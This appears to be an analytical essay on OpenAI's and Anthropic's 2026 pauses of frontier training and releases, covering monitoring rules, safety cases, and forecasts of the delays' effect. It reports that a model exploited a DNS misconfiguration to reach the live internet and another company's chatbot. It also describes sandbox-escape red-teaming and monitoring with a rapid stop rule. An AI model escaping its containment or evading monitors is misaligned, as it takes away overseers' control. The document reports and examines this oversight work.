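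OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The announcement describes the pause in the past tense, so it began earlier, but no start date is public. As of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

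OpenAI said its reasons were the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. That is the level above "High", which GPT-5.3-Codex had reached in February.

OpenAI gave no figure for the commercial cost, but wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring now uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, which is a lot for a company that had closed Sora in the spring partly to save computing power. The monitoring system alerts staff to suspicious activity, and they are expected to stop the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping work therefore no longer depends on an executive's order. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work, which people fear a code red will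 displace, to its newly secured systems first.

### The September escape

A month later, on 20 September, another model got onto the live internet. OpenAI had cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training and given them a stored copy of the web to practise on, but this one exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, the internet's address book. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

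OpenAI used the pause to attack its own systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that teams of AI agents had found previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the computer it runs on. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI had admitted in August that its security work was unfinished. Even so, the escape suggests some training had restarted too early.

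On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In April 2025 the company had released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and in December 2025 executives had overruled employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2. This time OpenAI delayed the release, which meant losing or postponing any revenue from the model.

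Some of the changes outlasted the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI also uses *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called these an "aspirational north star", and seven weeks later the company said it had introduced them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how rigorous they are. A central control can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

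The review rule does not guarantee a review, because OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also intends to keep the live internet out of frontier training only until better safeguards justify more access, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not describe those safeguards.

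### Anthropic's three measures

In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 30 November, Amodei was announcing delays of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed new laws. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said the field had to slow down.

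News reports sometimes conflated his measures. The six-week delay applied to a model's training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to the model's release. The release pause is a separate measure with no end date (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

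Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

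The release pause covers new frontier models and lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research with the model can start as soon as the company approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

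Amodei said the training delay was not prompted by a security or safety incident, or by any credible concern that one had happened. The release pause, by contrast, happened because Anthropic had found its filters inadequate.

The two delays also affect Anthropic's business differently. The training delay threatens its later income and its lead, since a model that has not begun training could not have earned anything this winter. The release pause postpones sales of models that were closer to launch, although Anthropic can keep selling its existing ones. Amodei called the delays to release and to internal use "costly" but gave no figure.

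### How much time the training delay buys

The next day, Lifland (2026) published an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about a day for every two or three weeks of delay. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses much less progress than the delay's length suggests. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

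The AI Futures Project expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, because it would apply again to each new model. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result does not independently support the group's estimate. It attributes the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

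Anthropic is not known to have replied to these estimates. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei had already argued that six weeks is "substantial", because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by six to 12 months at most. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

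The estimate is a strong argument against the training delay as a way to buy time. But it doesn't cover how much 100 extra people might improve the model's security and alignment in those six weeks, which was Amodei's stated purpose.

### Fear of their own models

The table puts the five questions to each order. In place of a target it gives the condition for restarting work.

| Question | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
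|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face hack and early evidence about Astra | A model's escape to the internet | No incident for the training delay; weak filters for the release pause |
| Named threat | Its own models' hacking | Its own models getting out | Theft, misalignment and misuse of its models |
| Condition for restarting | Tighter security and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Stronger containment | Satisfactory safety progress by January; better filters |
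| Work stopped | Some reinforcement learning, and research runs with internet tools | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model; release of new ones |
| Near-term income given up | Unknown | Some, if GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold | Some, from postponed launches |

Neither company cited a rival or a shortfall in sales as a reason to stop. Fear of losing rank and fear of losing short-term revenue were both reasons to keep going. Fear of losing revenue in the longer term might have favoured a stop, because another hack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, but neither company gave that as a reason.

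One objection to pausing is the fear of falling behind competitors. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company's pause had hurt its competitive position, and that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They proposed shared standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei wants legislation for much the same reason.

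### Published, not leaked

The urgent orders about competition mostly became known through leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic announced these safety stops themselves, and nobody has published the messages to staff. The companies explained their reasons at length, but they were writing for outsiders, so their explanations are weaker evidence of motive than a memo never meant to be made public.

The conditions for restarting training are also looser than they look, because Anthropic alone decides whether they are met. Amodei will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Google's code yellow of 2019, by comparison, ended when revenue met the forecast for a week, which anyone with the figures could check. Anthropic's test is still more of a condition than OpenAI set for its December code red, whose only known end point was a product launch. The safety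 orders also left more changes in place. After its pauses, OpenAI had new reviews, new monitoring and a ban on live internet access in frontier training.

### Whether caution pays

A public safety order can also improve a company's reputation. Amodei came close to saying this when he wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond well to them too. His "Race to the Top" strategy depends on caution being good for business, so that competitors will copy it.

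Anthropic had particular reasons to want goodwill in November. It had listed its shares on the 19th, in the largest public offering on record. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, without adopting the view himself, that some people had already read Amodei's September essay on slowing down as marketing for the share sale.

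Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, that was a paper gain of roughly $200 billion, probably far more than the six-week delay will cost. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption had spread that weekend, and they may have contributed to the rise. Amodei had little reason to expect such a gain when he told investors that products would be late.

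An earlier delay is better evidence that Amodei will accept a setback for safety when the public isn't watching. In February 2025, while he was closing a funding round, Anthropic's safety team warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, he told the team to take as long as it needed, and it spent nearly a week on tests before deciding that the model was less capable than it had feared. Amodei called the decision "painful". A week's delay is a small sacrifice, though. Amodei has also claimed to have often given up revenue, and Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

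OpenAI got less credit for pausing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort, but Axios headlined the article quoting him *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general accused it of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI then named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the arrangement also supported its commitments to the White House.

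Outside examiners matter more here than the companies' motives, because the public cannot see whether a company has paused training. One of the four, the nonprofit METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR also works inside Anthropic, alongside SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei describes their access as "employee-like", but Mowshowitz reports that outside examiners have less access than employees at both companies, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.
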